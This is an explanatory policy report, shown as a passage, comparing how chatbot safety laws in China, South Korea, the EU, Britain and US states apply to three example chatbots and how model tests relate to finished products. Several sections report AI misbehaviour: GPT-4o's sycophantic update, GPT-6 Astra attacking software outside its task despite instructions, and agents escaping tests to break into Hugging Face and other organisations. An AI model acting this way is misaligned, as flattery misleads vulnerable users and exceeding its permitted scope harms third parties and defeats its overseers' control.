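CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models rapidly. Re-testing after every important update would probably be the first measure to lapse.

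#### Services that imitate people

In July 2026, China introduced further rules for AI services that interact like a human. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft targeted apps like B and C. It would have required a security assessment when a company launched such a service and when the service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It would also have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a person to take over the conversation if the user expressed an intention to commit suicide. A threshold based on user numbers would cover a popular companion app built on a tiny model, which compute thresholds miss.

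### South Korea's combination of duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers both model size and user protection. Its implementing decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same threshold the American states use. Above it, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of its AI system and prepare for safety incidents.

The user-facing duties have no compute threshold. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users in advance that the product uses it, and must label the product's output. B and C would have to give this notice in South Korea. So would A's developer, which would also have to assess the risks of its larger model. The act has further duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care, hiring and lending, but ordinary companionship does not seem to be one of them.

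The Korean act therefore regulates all three chatbots but puts the heavier work on the largest, much as the EU does.

### Counting users in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act, which is separate from the AI Act, has special rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The rules apply only after the Commission designates a service. The service must then assess its systemic risks, including harm to children and to users' mental well-being, every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance each year.

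These duties are substantial, but many chatbots don't fit the act's definitions well. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, which hardly describes a service for private conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web is more likely to count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. In early 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it.

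A chatbot can also come under these rules as part of a larger service. The social network X was already a designated platform when the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 over its built-in chatbot, Grok. People had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them, and whether it submitted the required report on those risks.

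The legal question is what Grok could do inside X, so the amount of computation xAI used to train it is irrelevant. If B's start-up sold its companion to a large social network, the network might have to assess the companion's risks before launching it. The same companion in its own app, with two million users, would be far below the threshold.

### Proposals in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covers search engines, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot that searches several websites, or lets users share characters they have made, can fall under it. The Act left out private companion chatbots that do neither, and in February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content. Duties about illegal content would still leave out much of what worries people about companion chatbots, such as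 flattering users or making them feel guilty for logging off, because this is generally legal.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, is one of two parliamentary committees that want to go further. It reported in September that regulators lack the power to test some AI systems before release. It proposed a law under which high-risk systems might need approval first, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The committee also wants developers, product makers and businesses that use AI to check for human rights risks, because it thinks existing law puts too much responsibility on those who deploy AI systems and too little on those who build them.

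On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, one is the lack of mandatory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems are deployed. The committee proposed a new regulator that could require independent verification of companies' safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks cannot be controlled.

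Both proposals depend heavily on how "high-risk" is defined. Much of the business committee's report concerns the most capable models and AI agents that escape their test environments. If ministers based the definition on those, A might need an assessment while C could be released on the app store without one. Ministers could avoid this by including products that children form emotional relationships with, whatever model they run on.

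### How the rules apply to A, B and C

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 243 | Self-harm protocol, no tests | The same | The same |
| California S.B. 1119, if children can use it | Risk assessment, and audits from 2029 | Risk assessment, and audits from 2032 | Same as B |
| China, if open to the public there | Tests and filing | Registration, if A's model is on the list | Probably tests and filing |
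| South Korea | Notice to users and a risk assessment | Notice to users | Notice to users |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessment and audit, but only if designated | None at its present size | None at its present size |

The table assumes that only A's developer has revenue above $500 million. C's maker would have to do more in China than B's start-up because it runs a modified model on its own servers, while B's start-up uses a model that may already have passed.

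California's rules for children treat B and C alike. In the earlier example, a teenager tells a companion about thoughts of suicide. From July 2027, both companies would need a documented assessment covering that danger, and a protocol for responding to it, before they released a new version. For C, this might be the first safety assessment anyone had done on the fine-tuned model. The assessment would not have to include a long conversation with the persona and memory switched on, but without one it would be hard to call comprehensive.

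### Should product harms have their own laws?

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that frontier laws should stay narrow and cover only the few models that could cause a catastrophe. Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system, so she would leave them to other laws, which could refer to the frontier laws where useful. The same reasoning would put companion chatbots in a separate law.

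There are good practical reasons to keep chatbot testing duties separate from frontier laws. Judging whether a chatbot is manipulating a 13-year-old requires different expertise from studying pathogens. If frontier laws covered every harm, regulators would have to deal with hundreds of models and would have less time for the most dangerous ones. Developers whose models posed no unusual danger would also have to pay for audits and risk frameworks designed for more dangerous models.

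But if the frontier law is narrow, people are protected from other harms only if other laws cover them. An adult in California who becomes dependent on Chatbot C has S.B. 243's self-harm protocol and not much else. Separate laws can also put the duty on a company that cannot fix the problem. If A's model flatters people because of its training, B's start-up can instruct it not to but cannot retrain it. S.B. 1119 puts its duties on the operator and doesn't require the model's developer to help. Maldonado's cross-references could deal with this if a chatbot law required developers to give operators the relevant test results.

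People who want chatbots tested like other goods argue that a parent can't inspect a companion app any more than the wiring in a toaster, and so relies on someone having checked it before it went on sale. They also argue that a company that profits from long conversations shouldn't be the only judge of whether those conversations do harm. British MPs heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, which is roughly what independent product testing is supposed to prevent.

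The comparison with goods is limited because, unlike a toaster, a chatbot can discuss any subject and may change overnight after its release. Under China's tests, a model could pass with a high score and still fail every question about someone's health. Mandatory testing also costs a three-person start-up proportionally more than a large company, and a definition as wide as S.B. 243's could impose that cost on bots that raise no concern.

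These objections are good reasons to design the tests carefully, but they don't justify having none. California and China both require a new assessment after important changes, which partly answers the objection that chatbots keep changing. California also delays audits for smaller companies but still requires them to do the assessment.

The two positions are also more compatible than they sound. Maldonado's argument for keeping emotional harm out of frontier law is persuasive, but leaving that harm to product laws makes their quality matter more, and S.B. 1119 still lets each operator choose its own tests. California could improve on this by requiring operators to test their chatbots in long simulated conversations, with the persona and any permitted memory switched on, and to publish how often the chatbot broke each of the fourteen rules.

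## Judging what a model's tests show about the chatbot

California's risk assessments for companion chatbots don't start until July 2027, and operators can keep them private. Until then, the most detailed public evidence about a chatbot's safety will often be the model tests in a developer's system card. Those tests can protect the chatbot's users even if nobody has tested the product itself. But they can also miss serious problems, because a company adds other software to the model and keeps changing both after release.

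### How testing a model can protect a chatbot's users

A developer that finds a weakness can train the model to behave better, and products that use the model keep that training. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models the same spoken story, in which a quarrel turns physical and the speaker gets hurt. (Claude's API does not accept audio, so Claude received a transcript and measurements of the voice.) Each model received the story 30 times through an API, with no standing instructions, and all 120 replies told the speaker to get medical care. If Chatbot B's start-up had written no instructions, its users would probably still have received that advice.

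None of the 120 replies asked whether the speaker was safe, though, compared with 49 of 120 in the companies' own voice apps. The apps ran on different versions of the models, so the difference could come from the models or the software around them.

Chatbot C inherits its model's training too, but its maker has since trained the model to be more affectionate. That may have weakened some of the original behaviour, and the original developer's tests can't show whether it did.

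A company that builds on a model can also learn from published results. In an October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI compared the version from August 15 with an update from October 3 on a set of difficult conversations. The share of replies that OpenAI's policies allowed rose from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 93% on mental health. A start-up still using the August version would have had a good reason to switch. Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose a model, so it is hard to tell how often such results influence them.

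Finally, testing can delay or restrict a release. OpenAI concluded from its tests that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, which meant the model needed stronger safeguards before release. The company later suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because such safeguards might not be enough for future models, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Such a decision protects users of A and B, but it would do less for C's users, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model that C's maker has already downloaded.

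### What OpenAI's checks missed in 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The company had checked the update in several ways, which it describes in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

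| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Staff trying out the model in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | Included no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |

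OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update, but the other results were good. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The cause seems to have been a reward that OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial had much the same weakness, since it also used approval as a sign of quality. Such a trial is unlikely to catch a model that has become too good at winning approval.

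OpenAI first changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while engineers spent about 24 hours restoring the earlier version. The company also promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify.

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described a second weakness. The company says its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. Filters had also let some harmful content through because they rated it as less severe than it was.

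A test that scores only the model's first reply would miss the hotline problem. By October, according to The Decoder, OpenAI was reporting that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, based on the company's own test.

### From the tested model to the finished chatbot

Researchers have measured some of the differences by sending the same messages to a model's API and to the chatbot built on it. Their audits cover large developers' own chatbots, which resemble Chatbot A. Chatbot B adds another company's persona and Chatbot C adds further training, so either could differ from the original model by more than the audits found.

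#### System instructions

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest matching API models. They used nine sets of test questions and asked each question five times. The API models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and answered more consistently.

The largest gap came from a test of sycophancy. It used 100 forum posts in which people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, each paired with a version that reverses the moral positions. A model that sides with the writer in both versions is probably just being agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer in both versions 28.4 percentage points more often in the Claude app than through the API.

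System prompts seemed a likely cause of the differences, so the researchers added publicly circulated copies of them to the API requests for five of the models. The answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots' answers, but the average gap in scores, counting gaps in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date. The companies also don't disclose which version of a model answers in the app, so some of the gap may come from differences between model versions. Still, an outsider can't recreate a chatbot just by adding a leaked prompt to API requests.

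#### Web search and voice

Giving a chatbot a tool can change which version looks safer. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 questions about safety and social bias to GPT-5.3 Instant, both in ChatGPT and through the API. They asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which produced 4,812 responses. These are the results for the safety questions:

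| Correct answers | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| API | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% |

A developer that tested only the API without search would report the highest of these four figures, but users of a chatbot with search would get performance matching one of the lower ones. Because the questions were multiple choice, the study shows more about accuracy than about how ChatGPT treats someone in distress.

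Lee and colleagues' story about the quarrel comes closer to that. All 120 replies advised medical care when they typed the story into the companies' apps, but only 81 did when they played it to the voice versions. Grok's voice version gave the advice in 10 of its 30 replies. Spoken replies were usually shorter, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because GPT's were about as long as its written ones and nine of the 30 still left out the advice. The experiment used only one story, so it can't show how voice affects replies to other kinds of crisis.

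#### Filters, memory and routing

Some of the added software makes a chatbot safer than its model. ChatGPT can give the model a summary of warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous conversations. OpenAI reports that these summaries improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. The 39% figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to 97%. If Chatbot A's developer used such summaries only in its own app, Chatbot B would get the same model without them.

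Stored memories can also worsen the effects of sycophancy. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said this had happened in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Wang and colleagues switched memory off, and Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in. Leaving out memory made their comparisons better controlled but less relevant to a companion chatbot with six months of memories about its user.

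Routing means that a different model may answer when a conversation becomes dangerous. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. The benefit depends on how well the router recognises them. Suppose the reasoning model answers safely 95% of the time and the ordinary model 80% of the time. If the router recognises four in five sensitive messages, users get a safe answer 92% of the time. If it recognises only one in five, they get one 83% of the time, and testing each model separately would not show the problem.

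#### Long conversations

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 by having another AI model play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. They ran 14 such scenarios on each model, both in ChatGPT and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

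GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in ChatGPT, on a scale that combined how often and how strongly it flattered users, encouraged their ideas or gave harmful advice. It suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the API version looked safer. Readers therefore can't adjust an API score to fit the chatbot by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

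An average over the whole conversation can also hide when a model suggests outside help. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. Someone whose delusion deepens as they talk would be better off with GPT-5's pattern.

The study was small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately. Its 20 turns are far fewer than many people exchange with ChatGPT in one sitting. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, so they couldn't test memory.

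#### Updates after release

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with those from a benchmark that tested the same API model in mid-August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

OpenAI's October 3 update is the likely explanation, since the company's own scores for mental health and emotional reliance rose sharply with it. This change was an improvement, but the GPT-4o update shows that a model can also get worse from one week to the next. A test result applies to the version tested, and the name of the chatbot or model may not identify that version.

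### When the public gets a different configuration

Government tests can also examine a version of a model that the public never receives. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with the filters that block hacking requests (cyber classifiers) switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour.

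The same difference affected a test AISI published in December, in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested models lacked (Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). OpenAI said AISI had used a pre-release version, and that people who want wider access to the model's hacking abilities must pass an additional security review (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

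AISI says it switches classifiers off to find a model's maximum capability, according to Mobile Europe. This makes sense for a government that wants to know what a model could do if someone stole it or got around its filters. But the 29.2% figure doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT would do the same thing or show how well the filters work.

Removing a model's filters makes a hacking test harder for it to pass, so a good result is reassuring. But a companion app's persona and memory may cause the emotional harm, so leaving them out could make a test for that harm easier to pass. For example, the model inside B might encourage a lonely user to call a friend, but stop once the start-up tells it to act like a jealous partner.

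### Tested risks and alleged harms

In court, families mostly describe emotional harms of this kind, as the Raines do in their lawsuit over their son's suicide. OpenAI says a court has brought several mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in a single California proceeding. Kirgis and colleagues describe press reports from 2025 of users who developed delusions or psychosis after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency (OpenAI).

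System cards still give risky conversations less prominence than other dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main safety points. The first is about hacking, and most of the others are about attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, or a model that acts against instructions or avoids monitoring. Only the last is mainly about risky conversations, including those with users under 18.

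The card's detailed results cover harms closer to those alleged in the lawsuits. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals the danger. It also ran separate tests for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six.

OpenAI ran the tests for younger users with its protections for under-18s in place. Those protections apply when the company knows or predicts that a user is under 18. A 15-year-old whom ChatGPT takes for an adult might not get them. A 15-year-old using an app like B might not get them either, unless the start-up checks ages and passes the information on.

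The frontier laws don't require any of these tests, because self-harm and emotional reliance generally fall outside their definition of catastrophic risk. In April 2025, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. Six months later it was publishing scores for emotional reliance and mental health, and in 2026 it reported developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably influenced this change more than legislation did. But a company that publishes such results voluntarily can usually stop, and it can choose the questions and the pass mark.

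### A checklist for reading a system card

1. Which version did the developer test, and does the chatbot use it? Free users may get a different model from the one in the card.
2. Did the developer test the model alone or the whole chatbot? OpenAI ran many of its Astra tests "without system-level safeguards", so they measure the model.
3. Does the card cover the harm in question? A good result on hacking or biological weapons is no evidence about self-harm or emotional dependence.
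4. How long were the test conversations, and did the model have any memory of earlier ones?
5. What does the score count? Developers often use unusually hard cases, so a 5% failure rate doesn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. "Safer than the previous model" may still not be safe enough.
6. Do the protections depend on information about the user, such as age, that the chatbot may not have?
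7. Who ran the test? An independent result is worth more, especially if the tester used the public version.
8. What has changed since? The card's change log is a good place to look. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because it had set up the original test wrongly.
9. If another company makes the chatbot, has it published tests with its own persona, memory and filters switched on?

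## Checking which deployed systems have been covered

A chatbot's model may not have a system card, so an outsider checking whether a testing duty has reached that chatbot has to compare what regulators have asked for, what developers have published and what independent groups have counted. By early December 2026 the EU had sent developers several rounds of questions, but the replies were confidential, and California's first annual reports were not due until January.

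### The EU's first requests for information

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used it about three weeks later. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler dates the first letters requesting information to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. That can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on the letters on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

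Mondaq describes two sets of letters. The first, with questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety letters, so a user of Chatbot A couldn't find out whether its developer received one.

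The AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI *systems*, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The letters were about models, however, and according to Mondaq, a model provider can be fined for ignoring such a request or answering it inaccurately.

According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, so the Commission must have a working idea of which models those are. Developers also have to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

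Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions to Portuguese journalists on 9 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the letters asked how developers use outside experts to test their models, and she called such testing an obligation under the AI Act for very capable models. That is stricter than the written rules, because Article 55 requires evaluation but the requirement for outside evaluators comes from the voluntary code, which allows two exceptions. A developer that has relied on one of those exceptions may now have to defend it. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* quotes her as saying that all the companies had replied and that the Commission was analysing the answers.

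The Commission may also be taking a broad view of which risks matter. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of large-scale risks includes threats to fundamental rights as well as the four risks that every signatory of the code must assess. This could give the AI Office a basis for asking how a model treats children, though neither Mondaq nor Virkkunen mentions this.

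#### Questions about escaped agents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained internet access during tests and attacked three organisations. On 6 November the AI Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices.

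Both had reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen said the reports did not give her a complete picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. This matters for consumer chatbots because the EU's incident rules depend on the developer noticing the incident. A developer that overlooks an agent breaking into another company's servers could more easily overlook a suicide that followed private conversations with Chatbot B.

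Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies came on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

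Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

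Chatbot A's current model is already on the market, so this dispute would not change the developer's duties for that model. It could affect the next one, which the developer might run inside the company for months before release.

#### Can the Commission test a model itself?

A written reply is the company's own account of its testing, which the AI Office can check by evaluating the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers how developers must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how it conducts proceedings that may end in a fine.

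The Commission had much less power in the spring, when it depended on companies to volunteer access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still could not say whether it would get access to Mythos. By September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford.

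Mondaq expects the AI Office to carry out evaluations but reports none so far. If the Office evaluated A's model, the results would also be relevant to B, as long as the Commission published them.

Outsiders can try to prompt an inquiry. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint from such a company can give the AI Office grounds to investigate.

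The simplest public check would be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show which models the Commission considers covered, but a model missing from it could still be covered, because notification and any dispute over the classification take time. A user would also need to know which model the chatbot runs on.

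### What the training-data summaries reveal

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data, even if the model is as small as the one inside Chatbot C. The summaries are therefore a convenient way to see which developers are following the rules.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for public summaries just as enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39 and, despite the title, had evaluated 38. The lab graded them against the text of the AI Act and the official explanatory note. Average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The lab also thought that 20 models were missing a summary, not counting those whose developers have until 2027. It calls the analysis preliminary.

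The summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation, and the researchers came across some other companies' pages almost by accident. Many summaries were also vague about which models they covered. Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. No developer named the specific websites it had crawled, although the official template asks for them. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the researchers could find.

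GPT-5.6 Luna, the ChatGPT model for free users, had a summary, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. AIAL suggests this may be lawful, because one summary might be enough if OpenAI built Sol on Luna and the two don't differ significantly. AIAL plans to treat such models as separate in future. Without knowing how OpenAI made Sol, an outsider can't tell whether the missing summary is a breach.

Even a perfect grade for a training-data summary would not be evidence that the model is safe. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summaries help rightsholders see what kinds of content developers used and whether they respected copyright law. A developer could describe its training data in full without testing how the model responds to someone who mentions suicide. Equally, OpenAI may have tested Sol thoroughly but not published a summary.

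A summary still helps someone check coverage because it shows that the developer accepts it has made a general-purpose model. It may also give the date the model went on the market, which helps establish whether the 2027 deadline for older models applies. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to document their reasons for relying on that deadline.

The lab found 20 missing summaries among the models it knew about, while the Commission sent letters to more than 30 companies, leaving out any already in informal talks. The two figures don't conflict because one counts models and the other counts companies.

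### What American authorities collect

California has two kinds of record under S.B. 53, those that developers must publish and those that only the state receives. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out most of them:

| Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Large developer's safety framework | Anyone |
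| Transparency report on a new model | Anyone |
| Summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, with combined figures for the public from 2027 |
| Employees' reports to the attorney general | Attorney general, with combined figures for the public from 2027 |

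ZwillGen notes that both sets of combined figures must be anonymous. A reader might learn that the office received eight incident reports in 2026, but not whether any concerned Chatbot A. With so few developers covered, people will probably guess at the names and may guess wrong.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due at the same time and could change which companies the law covers, if legislators act on them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, lists this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report describes S.B. 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design their safety practices and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

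Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected a year earlier that S.B. 53 gives nobody a systematic way to do that checking. Carnegie's report partly concedes the point, calling for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI, so apparently few people know this subject well.

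If California dropped the revenue test, nothing would change for Chatbot A's developer, but a young company with a huge model would have to publish a framework. To cover the model inside Chatbot C, legislators would have to lower the compute threshold more than 55-fold, to below 1.8 x 10^24 operations. No threshold for developers would cover Chatbot B's start-up, because it hasn't trained a model.

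Outsiders can already compare a company's framework with what the company does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in early 2026 that OpenAI had broken S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The group could make this complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and an account of the model. The group could not take OpenAI to court, because only the attorney general can seek penalties for this kind of violation.

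Illinois will also require public filings from large developers starting in 2027, though lawyers disagree about some of the dates. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* puts the first transparency and incident reports in January 2028, a year later than the statute's text seems to require.

At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has asked the most direct questions about products. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harmful effects of companion chatbots before and after release. The orders were part of a study, so the companies had to answer but were not required to have tested anything. They covered finished chatbots and their characters, and the FTC did not use training compute to choose the recipients. B's persona is the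 kind of product the FTC asked about, but a small start-up was not among the seven.

### Why outside counts disagree

Published counts of what the frontier laws cover range from three to several dozen, mostly because people count different things.

The lowest figures use the American threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS found three models above it in May 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* refers to "a handful". For the EU's threshold of 10^25, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* gives a count of 12, citing Epoch AI data from April, while CSIS's figures from May add up to around 18. Developers are unlikely to have released six more such models in a month, so the two counts probably used different filters or different standards for separating reliable estimates from guesses. The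 CSIS figure deserves more weight because Tech Jacks Solutions is a technology vendor that tells its readers to verify some of the details.

Estimates of how many companies the state laws cover are higher than CSIS's count of models above the same threshold. Brookings estimated that S.B. 53 covers five to eight companies, and Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* names five that the similar Illinois law might cover: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A covered company must have trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations, so either some of those models are unfinished or missing from CSIS's count, or some of the companies are not covered. Outsiders cannot determine the exact number, because a private company may not publish its revenue and a company may have started a large enough training run without disclosing it. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation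 May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that affiliates' revenue counts too, so a small laboratory with a large parent can qualify as a large developer.

| Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Models above 10^26 | CSIS |
| 12 | Notable models above 10^25 | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| About 18 | Models above 10^25 | CSIS |
| 39 found, 20 missing | EU training-data summaries | AIAL |
| 5 | Companies potentially covered in Illinois | Mondaq |
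| 5 to 8 | Companies covered in California | Brookings |
| More than 30 | Companies asked about missing EU summaries | Mondaq |

Even for a single company, the count depends on what is being counted. Suppose A's developer trains its 400-billion-parameter flagship, later releases two updates developed from it, and trains its 100-billion-parameter model separately. That makes four releases with different names. The EU would probably count two models, both above 10^25 FLOP, because the updates would count as part of the flagship. California would count only the flagship as a frontier model, but the developer might owe between one and three transparency reports, depending on whether it considers the updates substantial. A count of companies would include the developer once, and its customers would see one chatbot.

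None of these figures measures how many chatbots run on a covered model. One model above 10^26 might serve ten thousand apps like B, and the counts would include none of those apps.

### How to check a named chatbot

Most of the public documents are about models or developers, so the check begins by getting from the product to the model.

1. Find the company that offers the chatbot and the model used on the plan in question. If a companion app doesn't name its model, its privacy policy may name the AI company that receives users' messages.
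2. Look for the model's EU training-data summary. Search the developer's help and legal pages as well as its model pages, and note exactly which models the summary covers and when they went on the market.
3. Check whether the model counts as one with systemic risk in the EU. Look for the list that Article 52 requires, then for a statement by the developer. Failing both, use a compute estimate well above 10^25.
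4. Look for the developer's California safety framework and a transparency report on the same model, dated no later than its release. From 2027, see whether the company is on Illinois's list of large frontier developers.
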